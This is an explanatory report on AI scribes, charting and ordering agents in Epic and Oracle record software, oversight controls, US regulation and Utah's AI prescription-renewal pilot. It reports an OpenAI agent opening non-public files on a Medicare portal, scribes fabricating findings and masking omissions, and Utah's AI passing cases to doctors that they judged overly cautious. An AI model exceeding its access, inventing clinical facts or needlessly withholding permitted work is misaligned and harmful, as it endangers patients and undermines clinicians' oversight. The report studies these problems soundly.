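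Randomised trials provide less evidence about accuracy. One by Lukac and colleagues in 2025 compared two scribes with a control group of physicians and covered 48,349 visits with a scribe. Fox and colleagues note that the trial measured errors by surveying physicians instead of auditing the notes. Surveys can still show that clinicians encounter fabrications. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who responded had seen them, including invented drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking histories. A fifth of those staff said they saw them often.

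None of these studies shows how often a missed error injures someone. The Stanford doctors rated possible harm, the message experiment involved no real patients, and Fox and colleagues used recordings with actors and invented cases.

### Why careful readers miss errors

Clinicians checking a draft read a lot of correct text to find a few errors. In the largest study that annotated AI-written notes sentence by sentence, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and considered 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a clinician reads about 68 sentences for each fabricated one and about 155 for each serious one. At the Stanford unit, each doctor had about 35 discharges during the ten-week pilot. If 2% of the summaries contained a fabrication, most of the doctors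 would have seen at most one.

A run of good drafts can make a reader less critical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

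Those radiologists saw a suggested category, not a page of prose. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, confident writing makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Two examples fit this idea. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary gave worsening disease as the reason a doctor had raised a patient's diabetes medication. The full record gave a different reason, which was that the patient had tolerated the starting dose and nobody had repeated the blood test yet. The invented reason is a very common reason to raise a dose, so a reader would have no cause to doubt it without opening the record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". Either word reads naturally in the sentence,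 but severe narrowing can be a reason to operate.

Omissions should be even harder to spot, because the reader has to remember what is missing. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told *Federal Practitioner*, in an interview quoted on The Hospitalist's site, that scribes also tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can mask an omission. A scribe that works from audio alone also can't document a finding that the clinician saw but didn't mention.

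*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is some evidence against the idea that people can't notice what is missing. A doctor who reads that a patient has chest pain knows that the reply should tell the patient to seek urgent care, and will notice if it doesn't. That knowledge is less useful for a long visit note, where the missing fact may be one that only this patient mentioned. The experiment had only four faulty drafts, too few to show at what point omissions become harder to notice.

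Time pressure adds to these problems, and drafts can make it worse. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patient messages, in which physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that software at a New York health system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and that staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Reading many useless drafts leaves clinicians with less attention for catching subtle errors.

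### Tired doctors also write poor notes

Imperfect drafts can still be worth using, because the alternative is often a note that an exhausted doctor writes at the end of a shift. The ward-round recordings in the opening section showed how much human-written notes leave out. If drafting with AI makes doctors less tired, it might also improve care in ways that wouldn't show up in an audit of the drafts.

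The Stanford pilot supports part of this argument. On a work exhaustion scale from 0 to 4, the doctors' average score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, a statistically significant change. But of the ten doctors who responded, two became more exhausted and three reported a higher mental load. The pilot had no comparison group, so something else that changed between spring and autumn could also explain the improvement.

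The tool saved little measurable time. The record software's logs showed that time spent in the summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. More than 65% of users thought the tool made them faster, and nearly a third believed it saved over 15 minutes per summary. A typical doctor can't save 15 minutes on a task that took less than 11, but the logs counted only time spent in the summary and would have missed any time saved on reading old notes.

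The investigators think this is because editing a draft takes less mental effort than writing one. That could make summaries less accurate, since a doctor who writes one from scratch has to reconstruct the whole stay and may notice an unresolved problem, while one who edits a draft can skip that work. But a draft could also improve accuracy by showing the doctor something they didn't know. April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and co-author of the study, recalled a draft that drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the admission but mattered to the family doctor.

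AI scribes may also save less time than clinicians hope. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, reports that they saved 13 minutes of record work a day, or 3%, based on two years of data from three products.

Direct comparisons of AI drafts with human-written documents give mixed results:

- Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, found that the AI text needed less editing than the physicians' text to approach a set quality standard. But the AI versions contained more fabrications. The team included employees of Epic, a company that sells record software.
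- At a Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs. The AI summaries were about as correct and more concise, but less complete. Both blinded reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's.
- In a study of 100 hospital stays covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, reviewers had no overall preference. The AI versions had more errors, with a low potential for harm.

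Across these three studies, AI drafts seem good enough to start from, but they contain more of the errors that a clinician has to catch. A fair comparison would be between a draft after an ordinary, hurried review and a note that the same clinician would have written in the same conditions. The studies don't provide that comparison because their reviewers judged the AI's unedited text.

An overworked doctor who would otherwise have copied yesterday's note may write a better note from an AI draft based on the patient's whole stay. But that doctor is less likely to check the draft carefully, so the units that would benefit most from drafts may also have the weakest review.

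### Checking for what a note leaves out

One remedy is to have software, such as an LLM judge, compare the draft with its source before the clinician reads it. However, Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges are worse at detecting missing facts than false or altered ones. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, either a missing fact or a false or altered one, and measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below the correct one. Eight judge designs did so at rates of 0.79 to 0.94 for false or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers made little practical difference.

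The judges did better when they first listed the facts established in the conversation and then checked the note for each one. This gave the model a specific question to answer, such as whether the note mentions the penicillin allergy, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. A version that did everything in a single request caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct ones. A version that checked the facts separately caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, and it could also name the missing fact.

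If 15.4% of 1,000 notes had an omission, as in the audit of the three scribes, the single-request version would correctly flag about 57 of the 154 faulty notes and wrongly flag about 52 others. Nearly half of its warnings would be false, and clinicians who see many false warnings tend to start ignoring them. The separate checks would give about 38 correct warnings and 23 false ones. Real performance will differ, because Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate the judges for notes from commercial scribes.

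Neither version could reliably detect when a fact was missing from its proper section but mentioned elsewhere in the note. Such omissions are common because clinical notes repeat the same facts in different sections. If the examination section leaves out a finding that the assessment mentions, a clinician who reads only the examination will miss it, but the software will find it in the assessment and not flag the omission.

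Clinicians can also concentrate on the parts of a draft that most often go wrong. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* suggests paying particular attention to social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms reported by the patient, which the scribes in that study omitted most often. Allergies and medications deserve the same attention, because the three scribes in the other audit often got them wrong. Ordinary software can do some checks without a language model. For example, the appointment system records which visits took place by telephone, so software could hold back any physical examination in those notes until the clinician explains it.

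Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to each physician's communication style made them 33% more accurate and reduced editing by 26%. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, warns that doctors could otherwise end up "playing AI janitor". But a draft in the doctor's own style may seem more trustworthy, which could make the remaining errors harder to notice.

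### Links from each sentence to its source

*Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a control that displays citations, so a doctor who doubts a sentence can find the note behind it without searching the chart. This should work well for catching errors such as "severe" in place of "moderate", or an invented reason for changing a dose, because the note either contradicts the statement or doesn't contain it.

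Fabrications were rare in the pilot, so the citations may have helped. But every draft used the same model, citation links and final check for unsupported claims, so the pilot can't separate their effects. A link also helps only if a doctor suspects the sentence enough to open it, and convincing sentences arouse the least suspicion. Citations may even reassure readers into checking less. An experiment could settle whether the links help by planting the same errors in drafts with and without them and counting how many of the errors doctors correct.

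Links also can't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no citation. In the antibiotic case, a link could have confirmed the true statement that the patient had switched to an oral drug, but the doctor would have had to read further in the cited note, or in another one, to learn that the treatment was already over.

The source itself may be wrong, and this will matter more as AI writes more of the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested what happens when one model summarises notes that another has written. The researchers added AI-written text to hospital records that predate language models. This text contained tentative diagnoses that the records didn't support. Some of these diagnoses passed into the summaries, and standard measures of summary quality didn't detect them. The added text was artificial, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals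 today.

Suppose an AI scribe adds an examination finding to the note of a telephone consultation, and a busy doctor signs the note. A summary tool could later repeat the finding and correctly cite the note as its source. A doctor who follows the link will find a colleague's signed entry that agrees with the summary. Only the recording of the call, if the clinic still has it, would show that nobody examined the patient.

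## Who may write to a live record in Epic's and Oracle's products

A scribe's draft becomes part of the record when a clinician signs it, and the companies that sell record software largely decide how that step works. Epic is the largest in the United States. Its software has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market and holds the records of more than 325 million patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Oracle Health is one of its main competitors. As of November 2026, both companies sell agents that draft notes and orders for a clinician to sign. Epic's agents also make some scheduling entries, and increasingly billing entries, that don't need a clinician's signature.

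| Product | What the AI prepares | What takes effect without a clinician's signature | Who approves the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's AI Charting | Visit notes and orders | Nothing | The clinician who saw the patient |
| Epic's Art, for messages | Replies to patients and explanations of test results | Nothing | A member of the care team |
| Epic's Emmie, for patients | Appointments, payment plans, answers to questions | Changes the patient asks for, such as a new appointment time | Staff, if Emmie passes the patient on |
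| Epic's Penny, for billing | Billing codes and appeal letters | Some billing codes, as Epic introduces autonomous coding | Billing staff |
| Epic's Agent Factory | Whatever the hospital designs | Depends on the hospital and Epic's limits | Depends on the hospital |
| Oracle's Clinical AI Agent | Visit notes, orders, suggested billing codes | No notes or orders | The physician, for notes and orders |

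### Notes and orders that wait for a signature

Epic released AI Charting in February 2026. Epic says it listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues orders based on the conversation. Corey Miller, an Epic vice president of research and development, told Healthcare Dive that providers must review the note and the suggested orders before the orders are placed. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that executives presenting the plans in 2025 compared the arrangement to a shopping cart. Orders and documentation collect in the cart during the visit, and the clinician reviews and signs them at the end.

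Signing at the end helps because the clinician still remembers the conversation. But a visit might produce a note and five orders, and a tired doctor can approve them all as quickly as one. A hospital that adopts such a tool should find out whether its clinicians have to open each order or can sign them all from a list.

Seven organisations were using AI Charting at its release, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*. By August, it was in use in more than 70 specialties, and nurses at 11 health systems were using it at the bedside. Nurses record many measurements in structured fields. A wrong number there can do more harm than a wrong word in a note, because software that monitors patients for deterioration also uses those fields.

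Art, the product family that includes AI Charting, also drafts messages. WashU IT, which serves Washington University in St. Louis, says that the AI never sends a message to a patient itself and that a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards each draft. At Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, Art drafts plain-language explanations of laboratory and imaging results, and clinicians can edit these explanations (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

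Oracle's agent works similarly. Since February 2026 it has drafted orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, follow-up appointments and referrals for a physician to review and approve, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*. It fills in each order using the conversation, the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences.

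These sources are useful because doctors rarely dictate every detail. A doctor who says "let's start amoxicillin" may not mention the dose, and the agent can take it from what that doctor usually prescribes. But a patient with poor kidney function might need a lower dose, and the doctor could easily miss this because the order looks like the ones they normally write. A review screen could mark which details came from the conversation and which the software supplied.

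Oracle's product page also describes agents that suggest billing codes and let nurses enter charting details by voice. Other functions are only planned, including drafting requests for insurers' approval, tracking referrals and verifying charges. Oracle warns customers not to base purchasing decisions on the planned functions marked with an asterisk.

### Appointments, billing codes and scan findings

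Patients can use Emmie to schedule appointments and set up payment plans. At Ochsner Health in Louisiana, patients had rescheduled more than 14,900 appointments with it by March 2026, which saved almost 750 hours of staff time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). That is about three minutes per appointment. No clinician needs to sign these changes, and the patient can notice a wrong date.

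Penny helps more than 200 organisations automate the coding of professional bills. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* reports that Epic planned for Penny to support autonomous coding, starting with emergency department and radiology visits. Future versions should finish coding sessions and submit appeals on their own, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*.

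Epic says many organisations using Penny have seen coding-related denials by insurers fall by more than 20%, but fewer denials don't establish that the codes are right. If Penny chose a code for a more serious illness than the patient has and the insurer paid the bill, the error would not appear among the denials. The code could then stay in the patient's data, and other software might later treat it as a diagnosis.

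Another Epic tool reads chest X-ray reports for incidental findings, which are suspicious things the doctor wasn't looking for. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, told TechTarget that the AI can add such a finding to the patient's record and schedule the follow-up appointment. It is unclear from her description whether anyone approves either step.

There is a good argument for letting software do this without waiting, because patients can be harmed when a report recommends a follow-up scan and nobody books it, and an unnecessary appointment is easy to cancel. Epic reports that the Christ Hospital in Cincinnati, which uses the tool, detects 69% of lung cancers early, compared with a national average of 46%. The hospital may differ from the average in other ways, such as how many people it screens, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

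### Agents that hospitals build

Agent Factory is Epic's platform for building, running and monitoring custom agents. Staff assemble an agent in a visual editor without writing code, give it the hospital's policies and decide when to deploy it. Early adopters are using the platform, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. ECU Health in North Carolina built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients. Epic says this agent saves an estimated 20 hours a week.

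Starting with summaries is cautious, but Epic describes the platform as one for agents that act across workflows. Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, told MedCity News (2026) that hospitals will deploy them with Epic's "existing guardrails and controls". He added that new tools sometimes go from concept to deployment in days or weeks. It is unclear from either statement whether a hospital could let its agent file an order without a signature. Adam Farren, who runs the competing company Canvas Medical, thinks hospitals should first succeed with narrow agents, because an agent has more room for error in a complex workflow.

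Epic expects hospitals to share the agents they build. Seth Howard, who heads research and development at Epic, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's Seth Howard on leadership changes and the company's vision* that early adopters test whether AI tools are safe and reliable, which gives other customers the confidence to adopt them. A hospital that adopts another hospital's agent would still have to repeat some of the tests, since it may store the same facts under different codes. Howard also presents the use of one medication list and one set of allergies by both people and agents as an advantage. A single list avoids contradictory copies, but if an agent makes a false entry, everyone sees it and nobody has a second list to compare it with.

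### Connections to outside software

In October 2026 Epic announced Connectors, which let its agents get information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Much of this is not yet available. Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's online directory from March 2027 (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). The connections will use standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools.

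Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027, and connections in this direction matter more for the accuracy of the record. Antonia Papajani, who manages Epic's relations with other companies, announced the plan in November but didn't specify which clinical functions those agents could use. It isn't yet clear whether they will be able to write to the record. In TechTarget's *EHR interoperability gaps threaten to limit AI's potential*, Michael Attilio, a hospital's chief medical information officer, describes OpenAI's current connection to Epic as read-only.

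Epic's executives say that patients and health systems should decide which applications connect. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," Howard said. A hospital that lets an agent connect therefore can't assume that Epic has checked it.

### Agents for routine visits

Diaz (2026) reported in October, in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, that Epic is also exploring AI agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays. This would go well beyond Ergo Visit, which Epic presented in August. In Ergo Visit, Art and Emmie suggest topics for the appointment, and the clinician can ask Art questions during it, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). The clinician still examines the patient and decides what to do. Only Ochsner Health and five other physicians were using it in August.

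If an agent conducted the whole visit, a clinician who signed the note afterwards could easily overlook a question the agent never asked, as could the physicians who reviewed AMIE's cases.

Large health systems are adopting clinical agents slowly. Jane Moran, the chief information and digital officer of Mass General Brigham, told Becker's Hospital Review that the system had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents because governance, security and monitoring have to come first. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents for patient follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but hasn't extended them to other departments.

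### One order and five controls

Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "Let's raise your lisinopril to 20 milligrams," and an agent prepares the order. If the agent writes through FHIR, the hospital has several ways to control and trace the order. An agent built into the record software may use internal connections instead, but it needs equivalent controls.

The first control is a permission limited to one type of entry. In SMART on FHIR, a widely used standard for connecting applications to records, a permission can look like this:

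`system/MedicationRequest.c`

The "c" stands for "create". With only this permission, the agent can add drug orders, but it can't delete them or write to the allergy list. The permission doesn't by itself distinguish drafts from active orders, so the server also needs a rule that accepts only drafts from this agent:

`POST MedicationRequest {"status": "draft", "medication": "lisinopril 20 mg", "frequency": "once daily"}`

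Permissions follow a standard format, but record systems differ in which write requests they accept, and the hospital decides which permissions to grant. Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI*, which is general advice for staff rather than a policy on patient records, recommends giving agents the minimum access they need and keeping that access read-only unless writing is necessary. Access limits can fail, as they did in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

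The agent also needs its own account. If it works through the doctor's account, it has all of the doctor's permissions, and the record may show that the doctor entered the order. Stanford advises separate accounts for agents where feasible. Hospitals can easily arrange this for software that connects directly, but some agents operate the screen as a person would. Brendan Keeler, a consultant, argues that developers do this because the screen can offer functions that the direct connection lacks. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* forbids staff from letting agents control active sessions in critical systems, including clinical ones.

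A provenance entry documents where the order came from. FHIR has a resource type for this, shown here in simplified form after Dr Lee has approved the order:

`Provenance {"target": "MedicationRequest/881", "author": "Device/charting-agent", "verifier": "Practitioner/lee"}`

A pharmacist who doubts the dose can then see that software drafted it and who checked it. The format is standard, but many systems don't use it this fully. Version 3 of the US core data set for exchanging records, for instance, includes the author's organisation and the time of writing, but not whether the author was a person or a program. Authorship is harder to record for notes than for orders, because a clinician may keep one AI-written sentence, rewrite the next and add a third.

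Provenance can also be lost when people move text by hand. Hawse Health, a clinic in West Virginia, chose not to connect its AI scribe to its record software, partly because the scribe was more reliable. Staff retype the scribe's text or paste it into the record later. Unless they label it, the next reader can't tell that AI wrote it.

An audit log records who opened, created, changed or signed an entry, and when. The security rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires US hospitals to have such logs, but whether anyone examines them varies. In this example, the log could show that Dr Lee signed the order two seconds after it appeared. If an agent uses a connector to act in another company's application, investigators may need that company's log as well.

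Finally, the hospital needs a way to correct or withdraw the order. Dr Lee can reject a draft. After signing, staff should mark the order as cancelled or entered in error and keep the original in the history, so that others can understand why someone acted on it. Record software normally supports this, but if the prescription has already reached a pharmacy, the hospital also needs to send a cancellation message that the pharmacy's software can process. Copies in other hospitals' records may also need correcting, as with the penicillamine entries in England.

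Under HIPAA, patients can ask a provider to amend their record. The provider generally has 60 days to respond and can extend that once by 30 days. It can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete. Someone then has to establish what happened at the visit, which is difficult if the hospital has deleted the recording.

### Approving each action or monitoring afterwards

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a scale of AI autonomy, from drafts that a clinician attests to, through tools that route messages, to agents that write to the medication list or the order queue on their own. As autonomy increases, oversight shifts from approving each action to monitoring many actions afterward.

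Goodman and Morgan, who study AI safety at the University of Maryland, call these arrangements "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026). In the second, the agent works independently and passes difficult cases to an expert. They compare that expert to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. This depends on the agent recognising its own limits, and they argue that AI is much worse at this than at solving diagnostic puzzles. They add that companies may lack incentives to build more cautious agents unless regulators push them.

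Approval stops an error before it reaches the patient, if the clinician notices it. It also makes one person responsible for each decision. But it takes time, and in the experiment with faulty message drafts, physicians missed two out of three.

A monitoring team that looks at many entries can find patterns that no single clinician would see, but requiring clinicians to approve each order can stop more errors before they affect patients, even if the clinicians miss most of them. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 orders a day and 1% are wrong. If clinicians review every order and catch a third of the errors, they stop about three of the ten. If a monitoring team instead checks 50 random orders at the end of each day, it will find one wrong order every two days on average, after the order has taken effect.

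Now suppose a software update raises the error rate to 10%. The chance that the day's sample contains at least one wrong order is:

`1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%`

It will contain five on average, enough to make the team suspicious. If 100 doctors each approve ten of the orders, a typical doctor has one wrong order that day. Those who notice it may correct it without learning that their colleagues had the same problem.

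Hospitals can therefore use both prior approval and monitoring for drug orders, and rely on monitoring alone where an error is visible and easy to reverse, as with most appointments. An insulin order needs approval first because checking it at the end of the day would be too late. The incidental findings tool falls in between. Booking a scan automatically carries little risk, but recording a finding that isn't there could lead to unnecessary tests.

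Epic and its customers already require review of AI Charting's drafts and track measures such as how many changes clinicians make to them. As with drafts of patient messages, few edits can mean good drafts or careless reading. The same uncertainty applies at Summit Health in New Jersey, where staff accept without edits 92% of Penny's responses to insurers' questions about medications. To learn which explanation is right, a hospital could compare a random sample of accepted drafts with the recordings or underlying records.

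Lindemann expects Epic to spend more time on tracking, auditing and evaluating its AI than on building it. Hospitals will need people for this work too, particularly for agents they design themselves.

### Federal rules and accreditation

No single US rule determines which entries an AI agent may make in a record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and other federal rules cover record software and privacy. State law generally determines who may prescribe.

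Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images or signals and that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. Among other changes, the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI tools for diagnosis or history-taking could now reach clinics without FDA review.

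The exemption fits a tool that suggests an order to a doctor, who can check the reasons and decide. It fits poorly when an agent places the order itself, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. A tool that only writes down an order the doctor dictated is closer to documentation than decision support, but AI Charting and Oracle's agent may do either, depending on how much of the order the doctor said aloud. The guidance sets out the FDA's current thinking and isn't legally binding.

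The federal health department certifies record software voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts. The certification rule adopted in 2024 requires developers to give users information about the predictive AI they supply, such as how it was developed and tested. It also requires a standard FHIR connection for reading records, but not for writing to them, which partly explains why write access varies so much between products.

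In December 2025 the department proposed removing more than half of the certification criteria, including the requirement for information about AI. Hospitals that want these protections would be wise to write them into vendor contracts rather than rely on certification.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group. It advises hospitals to make specific people responsible for AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, train staff, monitor tools after deployment and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify which entries need a signature, so each hospital has to decide that for its own agents.

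### Responsibility for a signed draft

A physician who signs an AI draft takes on much the same responsibility as one who signs a note typed by a human scribe. Medicare's signature guidance requires physicians who use a scribe, including an AI one, to sign the entry to authenticate it, but they don't have to document who or what transcribed it. A note can therefore meet this guidance even if the next reader can't tell that AI wrote it.

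An organisation that knowingly or recklessly bills the government for something false can be liable under the False Claims Act, even if Penny chose the billing code. An organisation that ignored repeated warnings about its coding software would have a weak defence.

The law is much less settled on how the clinician, the hospital and the vendor should share liability when a patient is harmed. A doctor who signed a wrong dose could argue that the review screen hid it, or that the hospital allowed too little time to check. The vendor could reply that its product requires review and that its contract makes the customer responsible. There is little case law on AI-drafted notes and orders to show how courts would weigh these arguments.

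Liability is even less clear if an agent files an order that nobody signed, because malpractice liability usually depends on whether a professional acted with reasonable care. State prescribing laws mostly prevent this for drugs, with exceptions such as Utah's waiver for certain prescription renewals. For other entries, a court might have to examine the hospital's decision to let the agent write at all, and the permissions and audit logs would be important evidence.

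## Prescription renewals in Utah without a signature on each case

Utah's waiver lets Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The state announced the programme in January 2026. The AI is eventually supposed to send most renewals to the pharmacy on its own, while doctors check a sample afterwards. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

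### What the state waives

Since 2024, Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time to test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is its contract with Doctronic, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. Under it, the state's licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The division also agrees not to act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal without direct contact with the patient.

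The waiver covers only renewals. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. Injured patients can still sue. Federal law still applies, though Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission from the FDA, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah requires telehealth providers to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it, but one exemption in the agreement frees Doctronic's AI from this duty. Doctronic does have to log every decision for review, but a patient's family doctor wouldn't normally see that log.

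### 192 drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs and combinations, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids and most drugs for ADHD. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and metformin for diabetes. Doctors usually use blood tests to monitor patients on either drug, and the memorandum itself says thyroid and kidney results can improve a renewal decision.

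### From the conversation to the pharmacy

Under the agreement, a renewal goes through these steps:

1. Doctronic tells the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain.
2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose, and matches the name to the verified identity.
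4. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network for pharmacy data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
5. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and blood tests.
6. It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
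7. The prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send a doubtful renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. The company charged $4 per renewal in January, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### How review is meant to shrink

| Patients | Renewals that a doctor reviews | Timing |
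|---|---|---|
| First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| Everyone after that | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Published accounts differ from this schedule. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, describes 250 reviews for each class of medication, but the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires them to check every case. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so either account may describe a later version.

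Reaching 250 patients isn't supposed to be enough for Doctronic to renew prescriptions without a signature on each case. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) says Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. Doctronic told AP in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

Each month, Doctronic has to report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of those a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. It also has to provide excerpts from a random sample of cases and report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it learns of. It probably won't learn of some of the harm, because a patient who ends up in hospital with a bleeding ulcer may never tell the website that renewed the pills.

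Becker's reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But when the state's office reviewed the company's terms of service in May, it found a clause stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

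### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board, which had learned of the programme only after its launch, argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

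The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to let the current stage continue, but it doesn't justify the later ones. Officials added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they have since set up a joint working group with the board.

The state justifies the later stages mainly as a way to improve access to care. The office's memorandum cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 US deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. The office also points out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. The office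 concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and missing test results matter most in long-term treatment.

### What agreement with doctors measures

Utah has published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this appropriate in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%.

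Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals, and the first doctor would hold back six or seven of them. Once doctors no longer review renewals before they are dispensed, those six or seven would go straight to the pharmacy.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals where the first doctor disagreed with the AI, and usually sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the figure from 91% to 97%. Because the second doctor reviewed only disagreements, this review could raise the figure but not lower it. The second doctor would also have to check a sample of the renewals the first doctor approved to find any that were approved wrongly.

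The doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the AI didn't discover it, both the AI and the doctor would approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state has begun an independent review and will use third-party evaluators in its expanded healthcare programme.

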